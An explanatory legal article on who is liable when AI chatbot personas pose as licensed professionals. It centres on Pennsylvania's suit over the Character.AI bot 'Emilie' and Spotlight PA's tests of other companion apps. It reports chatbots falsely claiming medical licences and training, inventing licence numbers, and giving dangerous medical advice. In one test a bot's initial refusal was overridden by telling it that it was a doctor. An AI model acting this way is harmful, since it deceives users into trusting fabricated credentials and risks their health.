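# Who is liable when an AI persona poses as a doctor, lawyer or journalist

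## The parties who can be held responsible and the laws that reach them

AI systems can hold a conversation, speak in a chosen voice and appear on video with a convincing human face. Companies and individuals have used them to create fake doctors, therapists, lawyers and journalists. Some are invented, and others use the name, face or voice of a real professional. Both kinds are synthetic personas, meaning characters, voices, faces or bylines that AI produces and someone presents as a person.

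Most of the law that applies to synthetic personas is much older than AI. A human impostor makes the false claim, gives the advice and usually collects the fee himself, so there is little doubt whom to pursue. When a chatbot has a medical title, those acts may be divided among a company that trained the model, another that built the service and a stranger who wrote the character's description. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who turn to chatbots for counsel, describes the American law as a mixture of product liability, rules against misleading advertising and scattered state statutes. Courts have settled little of it. The Congressional Research Service surveyed lawsuits over health-related AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) and found that most were at an early stage, with no rulings yet on the merits.

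### Four roles behind one character

Suppose a man creates a chatbot character on a website where anyone can make one. He describes the character as Dr Lee, a patient and reassuring cardiologist with twenty years at a teaching hospital. The website pays another company for access to a language model and sends it each visitor's message along with the man's description. Months later, a woman who takes a blood thinner finds Dr Lee in the site's search results and asks whether she can stop her tablets before a dental operation. The chatbot reassures her that a two-week break is perfectly safe. She takes the break and has a stroke.

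The man is the prompter, the person whose instructions created the persona. He never spoke to the woman, who is the user. The company that trained the model is the model provider, and it may well not know that Dr Lee exists. The website is both a deployer, because it used the model in a service, and a platform, because it hosts characters that other people made. If someone had posted a recording of the conversation on a social network, that network would be only a platform. The difference matters in American law because Section 230, as the Congressional Research Service summarizes it, shields online services from liability as "publisher or speaker" of information that another person provided. The website will therefore argue that Dr Lee is the man's work and that it only stored the character. The woman's lawyer will answer that the man wrote one line about a cardiologist's manner and nothing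 about blood thinners, and that the service produced the sentence that hurt her.

A single company often holds several of these roles. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), Character Technologies offers its own model through its own website and hosts over eighteen million characters made by users, which makes it provider, deployer and platform at once. Pennsylvania has sued the company over a chatbot named "Emilie" that gave a false medical licence number. The prompter and the user can also be the same person. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA in which characters on five other sites all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter chose a ready-made character where there was one, and elsewhere typed a description that generated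 a doctor. A user who creates a doctor character this way can hardly claim she thought it was a real doctor, though she may still have believed its medical advice.

The hardest of these questions is how far responsibility should extend beyond the company that runs a persona to the provider of the underlying model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts the AlienChat case, in which the defendants ran a Chinese companion app on another firm's language model. The app produced sexually explicit content at scale, and the defendants argued that this capacity lay in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court disagreed, finding that they had deliberately shaped the chatbot's behaviour. The same test would work quite well for dividing responsibility for Dr Lee. If the website had instructed the model never to step out of character, the website is largely responsible for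 the false reassurance. If the model would invent a cardiologist's career for anyone who asked, even without that instruction, more of the responsibility belongs to the provider.

American regulators have lately leaned towards sparing the supplier. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cancelled a settlement that the agency, under a different majority, had reached a year earlier with Rytr, a seller of AI writing software that could generate customer reviews. The Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, recognised three situations in which a supplier is liable for a customer's deception: it provides marketing material that is itself deceptive, it sells an inherently deceptive product, or it knows (or has reason to know) that the buyer will use the product to break the law. The Commission decided that Rytr fitted none of them,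 and its chairman had earlier compared the firm to makers of pencils and typewriters. The provider behind Dr Lee looks much like Rytr until somebody complains to it. The website is in a weaker position because its staff can see "Dr Lee, cardiologist" in its own search index.

The White House has gone further than the Commission. Its 2026 framework for AI law recommends that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. A Bloomberg Government commentary, *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*, criticises a New York bill for covering the business facing the user but exempting the upstream developer, which often controls the model's training, safety layers and core behaviour. Both positions have some merit, because the developer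 is the only party that can fix a fault for every service at once, but it also knows the least about any particular persona, such as Dr Lee.

Prompters have mostly avoided legal action. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) notes that Pennsylvania sued the company and not the user who wrote the persona. Prompters are probably seldom pursued because they are often anonymous and rarely rich, and an order against one of them leaves millions of other characters online. Their legal position is less clear. Law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Reason magazine, has suggested that courts could come to treat the model and the prompting user as co-creators, a status without clear precedent. The article also reports the argument that a company deserves some protection when it has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets round them. That argument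 would help a website whose filter a user had to trick, but would do little for one that accepted "cardiologist" without objection.

### What the persona claims to be

Dr Lee in the example is invented, so the persona wrongs only the people who believe in it. If the man had given his character the name and photograph of a real cardiologist, she would be a second victim, because her own patients might think she gives advice on a chat site. That could wrong her even if no patient ever acted on the advice. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed in 2024 to prohibit the impersonation of individuals, it cited the harm to both consumers and the people impersonated.

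Personas also differ in how much they claim, and most cases fall into three degrees. The strongest claim is a stated licence, as when Dr Lee tells the woman that he is registered in her state and gives a number. This is a false statement of fact that anyone can check against a public register. A weaker claim is to use a professional's title or manner without claiming a licence. Utah's prescription-renewal partner Doctronic, one of Athni's examples, markets itself as an AI doctor but disclaims any licence, medical practice or patient care. In the weakest case, the system makes no claim about itself and only gives the kind of advice a professional would give. A lawsuit that CBS News reported in *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) challenges ChatGPT on this ground.

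Bare advice is also by far the most common of the three. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) took 65 court decisions that had found unauthorised practice of law, the offence of doing work reserved to lawyers. They rewrote the facts as requests for help and put them to 23 chatbot models released between 2023 and 2026. None of the requests asked the models to play a lawyer, but the researchers' automatic classifier judged that 58.4% of the replies amounted to unauthorised practice by the courts' standards.

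Commentators disagree about whether the law should cover bad advice as well as false credentials. The Bloomberg Government commentary favours a narrow ban on false claims of a licence or human review and on the use of protected titles, partly because broader bans on advice invite free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. Escher and colleagues want authorities to use existing rules against the advice itself. The lawyers who reviewed a sample of their transcripts worried less about invented citations than about chatbots that never asked for the essential facts. Dr Lee's advice would have been just as dangerous from a chatbot with no name, but the title gives users a reason to act on it, which in many cases is what turns a wrong answer into an injury.

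### Who can complain, and under which law

Four kinds of parties might act over Dr Lee, and each needs a legal route that fits what it wants. The woman wants compensation. If the character copied a real cardiologist, that cardiologist wants it removed and perhaps payment for the use of her name. The state medical board or the attorney general wants the practice to stop and can act before anyone falls ill. The fourth is anyone outside the conversation who bears the cost, such as the health insurer that pays for the woman's hospital stay.

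Licensing law is the oldest and most direct of these laws. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids an unlicensed person to practise medicine, to purport to practise it, or to claim authority to practise it, whether through a title such as "physician" or in any other way. All but the first are forms of "holding out", or presenting oneself as qualified, and a persona can do this before it gives any advice. The state must prove the conduct and the absence of a licence, but not that anybody was hurt. If it succeeds, the court must order the defendant to stop; criminal punishment is a separate matter. Health Law Advisor's *Emilie Is Not a Psychiatrist* notes that medical boards and attorneys general usually enforce these laws. Although licensing law fits the false claim best, it gives no money to the person who was deceived.

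Under the equivalent rule for lawyers, anyone may give general legal information, but only a lawyer may apply the law to one person's situation. Escher and colleagues list jail, fines and orders to stop among the penalties for breaking the rule. They also note that someone who is not a lawyer is generally not liable for legal malpractice, because malpractice requires a lawyer-client relationship. Some critics think the rule protects lawyers from competition, since complaints come more often from lawyers than from consumers. Legislators can also change what the rule covers. After a federal court held in 1999 that the self-help program Quicken Family Lawyer was practising law, Texas amended its statute to exempt software that carried a disclaimer.

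Liability under consumer-protection law depends on the customer's impression. The Federal Trade Commission considers an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if the point matters to their decision to buy or use the product. Implied claims count, so "Dr Lee will look at your symptoms" may be enough without any mention of a licence. Fine print cannot correct a false impression that the rest of the advertisement creates. The agency can order a company to stop, and later violations carry a fine of $53,088 per day per advertisement. Some companies have also had to refund their customers. Every American state has a similar statute, enforced mainly by its attorney general, and many of these laws also let injured consumers sue. The conduct must be commercial, so the law probably applies to the website that sells subscriptions but not to the man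 who wrote Dr Lee for fun.

Negligence is the natural claim for the woman's medical costs. According to *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she must show that the defendant owed a duty of care to a person it could foresee, that it breached that duty, and that damage followed. Much depends on whose standard of care applies, and the firm notes that professions often set it. A cardiologist who told a stranger to stop a blood thinner without asking why she took it would very likely have breached the profession's standard. A website operator would argue for the standard of a careful website operator, which no profession has written down. She must also prove that she stopped the tablets because of Dr Lee, and the saved conversation would be her best evidence.

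Product liability lets a plaintiff recover money without proving carelessness. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant sold a product, that its design, manufacture or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the injury. The hard part is showing that an AI app is a product. Many courts used to limit the rule to tangible things such as cars and drugs, partly because they were reluctant to impose strict liability for ideas. Some now accept that an app can be a product where the complaint concerns features its developer designed and controls, and at least one has let such a claim proceed against the supplier of the model as the maker of a component. The woman would therefore have a stronger claim if she challenged the missing warning, or the lack of any check on medical titles, rather than the sentence about the two-week break.

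A professional whose identity an AI persona copies may have a claim under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, voice or identity. In the usual American form, the plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity for its own advantage without her consent. If she succeeds, she can recover money and get a court order to stop the use. State statutes vary considerably, and a website's operator may argue that the user who prompted the persona, rather than the site, used the identity. If the persona is an invented professional, nobody can bring this claim.

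Defamation law protects reputation. The real Dr Lee would have to prove that the defendant was at fault for a false statement of fact about her that reached at least one other person and damaged her standing. The usual remedy is damages, because American courts are wary of orders that forbid speech. OpenAI has won one such case, over false statements by ChatGPT. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025 because its warnings meant that no reasonable person would take the output as fact, and because its work to prevent such errors showed that it had not been negligent. That defence is harder to make when a character insists that he is a doctor and the warning is at the foot of the page, although a role-play site can reply that its visitors come for fiction.

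Disclosure duties are the newest route to liability, and breaches of them are the simplest to prove. They require a company to tell people when they are dealing with a machine or seeing AI-made content, as the EU's AI Act does. A company that omits the label breaks the law even if nobody was fooled, and typically faces a fine or an order rather than having to pay compensation. Bills in the US Congress, described in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), would require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. A label might have stopped the woman from trusting Dr Lee, but it would not have made his answer any safer.

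### Why journalists are different

If the man had typed "Dana Lee, health correspondent" instead, no licensing board could act against him or the website, because reporters in most democracies need no licence. The absence of licensing is a matter of principle. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, regards journalism as a function that full-time reporters share with bloggers and others who publish their own work. It considers general state licensing of journalists incompatible with freedom of expression, and accepts accreditation only where it is necessary for privileged access to certain places or events.

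Some countries have licensed journalists. In Costa Rica, a journalist named Schmidt was charged in 1980 with practicing a profession illegally because he had not attended the national university. The Los Angeles Times' *Latin Licensing of Journalists* counted ten other Latin American countries that gave national journalists' associations similar licensing power. Costa Rica's government later asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights whether compulsory licensing was lawful, and all six judges found it incompatible with the American Convention on Human Rights (Zagaris, 1986, *Inter-American Court Declares Licensing of Journalists Illegal*).

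Claims over a false journalist rest on identity, deception or reputation. A real reporter whose byline appears on machine-written articles can invoke the right of publicity, or sue for defamation if the articles make her look incompetent. Readers can allege deception, but they must show that the byline affected a decision to buy or use something, which is difficult when the article was free. Someone defamed in an invented journalist's article can sue the publisher, within limits that protect the press. The Human Rights Committee, for instance, urges states to consider not penalizing people who publish untrue statements about public figures in error and without malice.

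Many of the consequences of inventing a journalist therefore arise outside the courts. Legal responsibility means that a court or an agency can impose a payment, a fine or an order. Reputational responsibility is the loss of trust, customers or standing that follows exposure, and it requires neither a statute nor proof of damage. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026), lists it as a separate risk for chatbot developers, alongside regulatory action and private lawsuits. Reputational responsibility also falls on different parties, since readers who discover that Dana Lee does not exist will blame the publication, and few will learn which company's model wrote her articles.

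## A chatbot that claimed a medical licence: Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

Pennsylvania's suit over the chatbot "Emilie" is the most straightforward of the cases about false doctors, because it rests on a false claim to a licence and involves no injured patient. The Pennsylvania Department of State filed it on 1 May 2026 on behalf of the State Board of Medicine, which licenses doctors. The case, No. 220 MD 2026, is before the Commonwealth Court. The state is asking the court to order Character Technologies to stop practising medicine, and is not seeking money. According to *Character flaw* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McDermott, this was the first enforcement action to accuse an AI chatbot of practising medicine without a licence.

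State officials had been looking for such a chatbot. In February, Governor Josh Shapiro's administration opened a hotline and an online form for complaints about bots that pose as professionals. The Department of State also formed a 12-member task force to examine whether AI companions were breaking the licensing laws. A department investigator in Harrisburg, the state capital, opened a free Character.AI account with his government email address. He made a character through which he could talk to the others, and searched the site for "psychiatry".

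The search returned many characters, and he chose Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could find out whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

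The chatbot also claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and held full registration with the UK's General Medical Council. The investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, his home state. It said it was, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The petition does not state how many users there were or identify anyone who took Emilie for a real psychiatrist.

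### The four acts that only a doctor may perform

Section 422.10 of the Medical Practice Act bans practising medicine, purporting to practise it, claiming authority to practise it through a title, and claiming that authority in any other way. The Act calls the last two "holding forth", and doing any one of the four violates it.

Actual practice is the hardest of these to prove against a chatbot. The Act defines medicine by its objectives of curing disease and preserving health. Emilie was given a list of symptoms, mentioned depression and offered an assessment, but the petition does not describe one taking place. Character Technologies could also reply that the objective of the exchange was entertainment. The law firm Cooley's *AI Chatbots' Medical Claims Draw Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) distinguishes a chatbot that offers generic tips on stress from one that asks about symptoms, offers a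 diagnosis or recommends treatment. Emilie was close to practising by that measure, and a longer conversation might have settled the point.

Purporting to practise is easier to show. Someone who tells a patient that an assessment is within her remit as a doctor is presenting herself as a practising doctor, even if the assessment never happens. The Act's ban on titles is also broad. It names several, including "physician" and "doctor of a designated disease", and makes clear that the list is incomplete. The state argues that "psychiatrist" is covered. "Doctor of psychiatry" does not exactly match the listed wording, because psychiatry is a specialty and not a disease, but a court is unlikely to give that difference much weight.

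The false licence number most clearly falls under the last and widest of the four bans. A licence number serves only to show that its holder may practise, and anyone can check it against the state's register. Cooley's lawyers think the bar for proving a violation "appears low", and that the title, the claimed training or the number might each be evidence of holding out.

Section 422.38 makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or to "attempt to offer" to practise it, without a valid licence. It also lets the board ask a court for an injunction ordering the defendant to stop until it obtains a licence.

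The same section does not require the board to prove an injury, so an investigator's test conversation can support the whole case. The investigator knew he was talking to software, took no advice and suffered no harm, so a negligence claim on the same facts would fail. Licensing law exists to keep unqualified people from treating patients, and a board that had to wait for an injury would be acting too late.

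The company's lawyers may well try to use a gap in the state's argument. Section 422.38 covers practising and offering to practise, while the language about titles and holding forth is in section 422.10. The petition's single count is under section 422.38 and treats section 422.10 as the definition of unauthorised practice. If a court read the two sections separately, a false licence number alone would break section 422.10 but might not allow the board to seek an injunction. The state would then have to rely more on Emilie's offer to book an assessment, which looks very much like an offer to practise.

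### Whether the company holds out when a character speaks

Both sections apply to a "person". The Shapiro Administration's announcement paraphrases this as any "individual or entity", and American statutes ordinarily use "person" to include companies. A chatbot, however, has no legal existence and cannot own anything or appear in court. AP's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) noted that the case could raise the question of whether AI can practise medicine or only regurgitates material from the internet.

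The state has mostly avoided that question by suing the company alone. Its petition gives two versions of its theory, which are not equivalent. In one, Character Technologies practises medicine "by allowing" a character to present itself as a doctor while talking to the public. In the other, the company itself practises "through the use of" its AI system. The first version makes the company sound like a landlord who tolerates a fake clinic in his building, while the second makes it closer to the clinic's owner.

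The clinic version seems the better description of the false licence number. Suppose a company ran a telephone line on which a recorded voice claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Few people would doubt that the company was holding out, even though no employee ever spoke to a caller. Brown (2026) takes this general view in *No AI Law, No Problem*, arguing that licensing laws likely apply to AI tools as they do to people. The comparison is imperfect because the telephone company would have chosen the recording, whereas nobody at Character Technologies, as far as the petition shows, decided that Emilie should have a Pennsylvania licence.

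The company could compare itself to a theatre. An actor who plays a surgeon does not practise medicine, and neither does the theatre, because nobody on stage asks the audience to believe the actor is a surgeon. How well the comparison holds depends on whether users understand that the chatbot is playing a role. The company's main defence addresses that question.

It is also unclear how much the company's knowledge matters. The provisions quoted in the petition do not require the defendant to know that the claim is false. A court might still want a reason to attribute Emilie's words to the company, and the company's control over the service would be one. Character Technologies owns the model, runs the search function that led the investigator to Emilie and sells a $9.99 monthly subscription with priority access.

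The company also had warning that chatbots might claim false credentials, so it could hardly call Emilie's answer unexpected. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that user-made therapists on Meta's AI Studio, a similar service, were reciting invented licence numbers. One offered to guide the reporter through checking its credentials with the licensing boards. McDermott notes that in August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had misled consumers by presenting chatbots as mental health tools. By January 2026 the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) was warning that chatbots may falsely claim professional qualifications.

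Other states have addressed the "person" problem directly. California's attorney general took the position in January 2025 that only humans can hold a medical licence there, Alston & Bird report. Delaware recently passed a law that forbids any "nonhuman entity" to use professional health titles or practise medicine, according to Cooley. Character Technologies might argue that Delaware would not have needed the law if older statutes covered software, but this argument is fairly weak because legislatures often spell out what a court would probably have decided anyway.

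### Section 230 and the authors of Emilie

A user created the Emilie character, according to the law firm Dechert (2026), and wrote its profile line. The company's model then generated Emilie's replies. The petition quotes only the profile line, but a creator can give a character a more detailed personality than that, so the detail about Imperial College could have come from either the user or the model. The licence number almost certainly came from the model, because Emilie gave it in answer to a question about the investigator's own state.

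Kindroid, a competing service, told Spotlight PA that when a user has set up a character as a physician and someone asks for its licence number, the model produces plausible text to match the role, just as it would invent a patient history. The model has no connection to the medical board's register.

The split matters because of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. In Reason's example of an ordinary case, the victim of a defamatory Facebook post can sue its author but not Meta. For the defence to apply, the defendant must run or use an online service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from "another information content provider".

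Most disputes about AI concern the last part. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one piece of content can have several providers, and a service that helped write it is not protected just because others contributed too. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that applied this definition to LiveRamp, a data company that sold dossiers on people, and denied it protection because it was at least partly responsible for creating them.

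A separate provision of Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It has little bearing on Emilie, since Pennsylvania is not complaining about anything the company removed. Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and intellectual property, but not for state licensing law. The statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, so Pennsylvania cannot escape the defence merely because it is a state.

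Section 230 protects Character Technologies most strongly against claims over the profile. Another person wrote "Doctor of psychiatry", and an order to remove that line would treat the company as its publisher. Courts still readily apply Section 230 in such situations. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed, with permission to amend, a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs had accused Google of falsely advertising the store as safe, and that the judge held that Section 230 barred the claims.

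The licence number is much harder to defend. No outside person supplied it, and it is the very thing that makes the conversation unlawful. Two rulings of March 2026 in suits against Meta, which Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, compares, show the difference. In the Bouck case the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the advertisements. In the Suddeth case the plaintiffs concentrated on how Meta's algorithm had amplified advertisements, and the defence succeeded. Emilie's number resembles the text in Bouck. (The Bouck plaintiffs lost in the end, since the court later found that federal securities law pre-empted their claims. Getting past Section 230 only lets a plaintiff go on to prove the rest of the case.)

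According to Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect AI output. The usual objection is that a language model only recombines what other people have written. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this objection should fail where a plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and the law still holds them responsible. The claim that Emilie was licensed is a good example of a new falsehood, because no such psychiatrist existed and so there was no earlier claim about her licence to recombine.

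The law firm Crowell & Moring, however, argues in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that Section 230 can extend to generative AI, drawing on the Supreme Court's description of Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and "agnostic" about content. That description comes from a 2023 case about liability for aiding terrorists, in which the Court did not interpret Section 230. The case also concerned software that delivered other people's posts, whereas the model behind Emilie composed the message. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that he expects courts to stretch the statute as far as they can for policy reasons. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection.

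Recent decisions are going against Walke's prediction, at least early in a case. In July 2026 Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen found courts increasingly reluctant to apply the Section 230 shield to generative AI on a motion to dismiss, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's summary of their article (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026). Blavin was among the defence lawyers in Meta's appeal over social media addiction, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the trend.

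### What the platform design rulings add

Besides the user's profile and the model's answer, the case involves the company's search engine, which offered Emilie to a person who had typed "psychiatry". Quinn Emanuel's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) describes a split among courts over whether Section 230 covers such choices. In 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Pennsylvania, let some claims proceed against TikTok over an algorithm that had allegedly steered harmful videos to a child, reasoning that such a feed may be the platform's own product. In 2025 a New York appeals court held that recommendation algorithms are protected editorial functions, and the Fourth Circuit also ruled for Meta.

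The Third Circuit's reasoning might help Pennsylvania, although a state court does not have to follow it. That reasoning fits the facts poorly, because the investigator chose the search term and picked Emilie from the results, while TikTok selected the videos in the child's feed. The petition also does not plead a defect in the search function. The state would probably do better to focus on what the chatbot wrote.

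In the most recent appeals ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Meta tried to appeal immediately after a trial judge refused to dismiss many claims about the design of Facebook and Instagram. Pennsylvania was one of the states suing. On 10 August the court dismissed the appeal, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early must therefore normally wait until the end of the case to appeal.

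That ruling does not bind Pennsylvania's courts, which have their own rules on appeals. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide the merits of the Section 230 arguments. But if other courts agree, chatbot companies will have to disclose how their systems work before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 protects them. In Emilie's case, those records would show what the creator typed and what the model added.

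The same litigation also shows that Section 230 can limit a state's case without ending it. The trial judge had found it "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims, and barred those that attacked Meta's role as publisher of other people's content. A Kentucky court went further in the state's favour, rejecting TikTok's Section 230 defence to claims over addictive features and misleading statements about safety, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*.

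### Fiction and disclaimers as a defence

Character Technologies does not comment on pending litigation, but it gave reporters a general reply, which Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) quotes at length. The company said that users create the characters, which are fictional and intended for entertainment and role-play. It said every chat carries a prominent disclaimer that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. It also said that further disclaimers warn against relying on characters for professional advice. The petition does not mention any of these disclaimers.

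Users create the characters, but that helps the company only with the parts users wrote. Its claim that the chats are fiction is stronger, because it can fairly say that the investigator got the scene he asked for. "You are her patient" reads like an instruction in a game, because it gives the visitor a part to play, and the investigator had made a character of his own before he opened the chat. Nothing in the petition shows him stepping out of the story to ask whether Emilie was a real person, and a model playing a psychiatrist would be expected to claim a psychiatrist's qualifications.

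The state responds that some people who search for "psychiatry" want help with real symptoms. A licence number has no obvious dramatic purpose, and Emilie's answer about Pennsylvania matched the investigator's actual location. A user who asks whether her doctor can legally treat her in her own state may well be checking whether the doctor is real, and Emilie's reply would have reassured her.

Dechert also describes the argument that someone who has been told an interaction is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This is a serious defence where the plaintiff has to prove reliance. It resembles the reasoning that helped OpenAI win its defamation case in Georgia, where the question was how a reasonable reader would understand ChatGPT's output. The argument is much weaker in Pennsylvania because the Medical Practice Act does not require anybody to have relied on the false claim.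 The disclaimers are still relevant to whether Emilie was holding forth as a doctor at all, since users see them at the top of the page.

A general warning has trouble outweighing a specific false claim. Character.AI shows the same warning in every conversation, whether the character is a wizard or a psychiatrist. Emilie's claim to hold a licence came after the warning and answered a direct question. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA she doubted that disclaimers get through to users, who often ask AI about their symptoms as they would a search engine. That is one doctor's impression, and the number of Emilie's users who noticed the warning would help the court more, but no such figure is public.

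Cooley warns that a state may use a company's disclaimers to prove that it knew the law. The firm draws a parallel with medical devices, whose purpose the Food and Drug Administration judges from their design, advertising and actual use, even if the seller denies that purpose. Cooley recommends enforcing limits on medical conversations in the model and in content moderation, and McDermott likewise warns that disclaimers are no safe harbour. Both firms advise companies that may face such suits, so their advice is naturally cautious, and neither can cite a ruling on disclaimers under a medical licensing law. New York's pending bill S7263, on chatbots that pose as professionals, would stop operators from escaping liability by notifying users that the chatbot is not human.

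The disclaimers look like a partial defence. They might persuade a court that the title "Doctor of psychiatry" on a role-play site is fiction, as it would be in a novel. They are a weaker defence for the licence number, which the company's own system invented. The company could block such numbers without spoiling many stories. Character Technologies may also argue that its characters' words are free speech, as it already has in the Garcia case in Florida.

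### False licence numbers on five other services

In June 2026, White found false Pennsylvania licence numbers on five services besides Character.AI: Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. They were among ten popular companion and role-play chatbots that Spotlight PA had picked from online articles and message boards. A reporter described hypothetical symptoms to ready-made and newly generated doctor characters and asked for a diagnosis.

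Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" was the most similar to Emilie. It was a ready-made character with more than 1,300 followers and more than 37,000 "connectors", the site's own measure of use. It suggested that the reporter might have depression and asked about family history. When the reporter asked for credentials, it claimed five years of practice and gave the licence number "12345". By suggesting a possible diagnosis and asking about family history, Dr. Jenna came closer than Emilie to actually practising medicine, the hardest violation of the Act to prove.

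Replika and Nomi require users to create their own characters. The Replika character at first declined to give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it supplied a false licence number on request. A prosecutor would have difficulty presenting this as holding out to the public, because the only member of the public involved was the reporter, who had made the character a doctor. The Act does not require a deceived patient, but "holding forth" surely implies an audience that might believe the claim.

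White also tried the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini, and none claimed to be licensed under the same circumstances. This matters to the state's case because it suggests that a company can train or instruct a model to refuse. It does not prove that Character.AI could do so without harming its product, since a general assistant has no need to stay in character. A rule against giving licence numbers would be a smaller change than a rule against fictional doctors.

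The test was small and does not show how often users encounter such claims. White deliberately asked for credentials, and the article does not give the number of attempts on each service. These limits hardly matter for the licensing question, since Pennsylvania built its own case on one conversation. The results are still evidence that Emilie's answer was not a rare malfunction.

Replika said it had never offered itself as a medical triage service, and that it had already taken measures, before any court had ruled, to address "valid concerns" from the state's lawsuit. Kindroid pointed to terms of service that limit its products to entertainment and creative exploration, and declined to comment on possible legal action. The other three companies did not answer questions about their safeguards.

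### The case in December 2026

By early December 2026 neither side had announced a ruling, a settlement or a move to federal court. The notice attached to the petition gave Character Technologies 30 days from service to file its defences or objections, after which the case could proceed without the company. So far the company has defended itself publicly largely through statements to the press.

In its petition, the state asks for a cease-and-desist order. In its announcement, the Shapiro Administration said it is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would bind the company while the case continues, so users could see a change sooner. The court could grant the injunction based on the false licence number alone and leave the harder arguments about fiction and Section 230 for later.

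A final order to stop practising medicine would not specify what Character Technologies must change. The company could delete every profile with a medical title, block its model from claiming licences, or do either only for users in Pennsylvania. Section 230 gives it the strongest grounds to resist deleting profiles, since users wrote them. Blocking the claims would change the company's own model, and would also have prevented Emilie's answer regardless of the profile's wording.

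The governor's four legislative proposals for companion bots cover age checks, responses to talk of self-harm or violence, reminders that no human is present, and sexual or violent content involving children. None would forbid a bot to claim a professional licence. For that, the state is relying on the Medical Practice Act and on the Commonwealth Court being willing to apply it to a company whose software made the claim.

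## A therapist persona and the supplier behind it: Garcia v. Character Technologies and Google

Pennsylvania sued only Character Technologies, but an earlier Florida case also named Google, on the theory that Google had supplied much of the technology. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023, and he killed himself in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

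Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and became deeply attached to one of them. He also used characters that posed as professionals, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). Although the false therapist is a small part of the story, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to consider it when she ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025).

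A defendant who moves to dismiss argues that the plaintiff would lose even if her allegations were true. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make liability plausible, without hearing witnesses or making findings about what happened. A plaintiff whose claim survives can demand the defendant's documents and try to prove her case. The judge's reading of the law may persuade other courts, but it does not bind them.

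### The claims that survived

Judge Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law requires outrageous conduct, typically involving offensive physical contact, that is directed at the plaintiff or occurs in her presence. Sewell's conversations took place on his phone and other devices, without his mother present. Relatives of other people misled by an AI persona will usually have the same problem.

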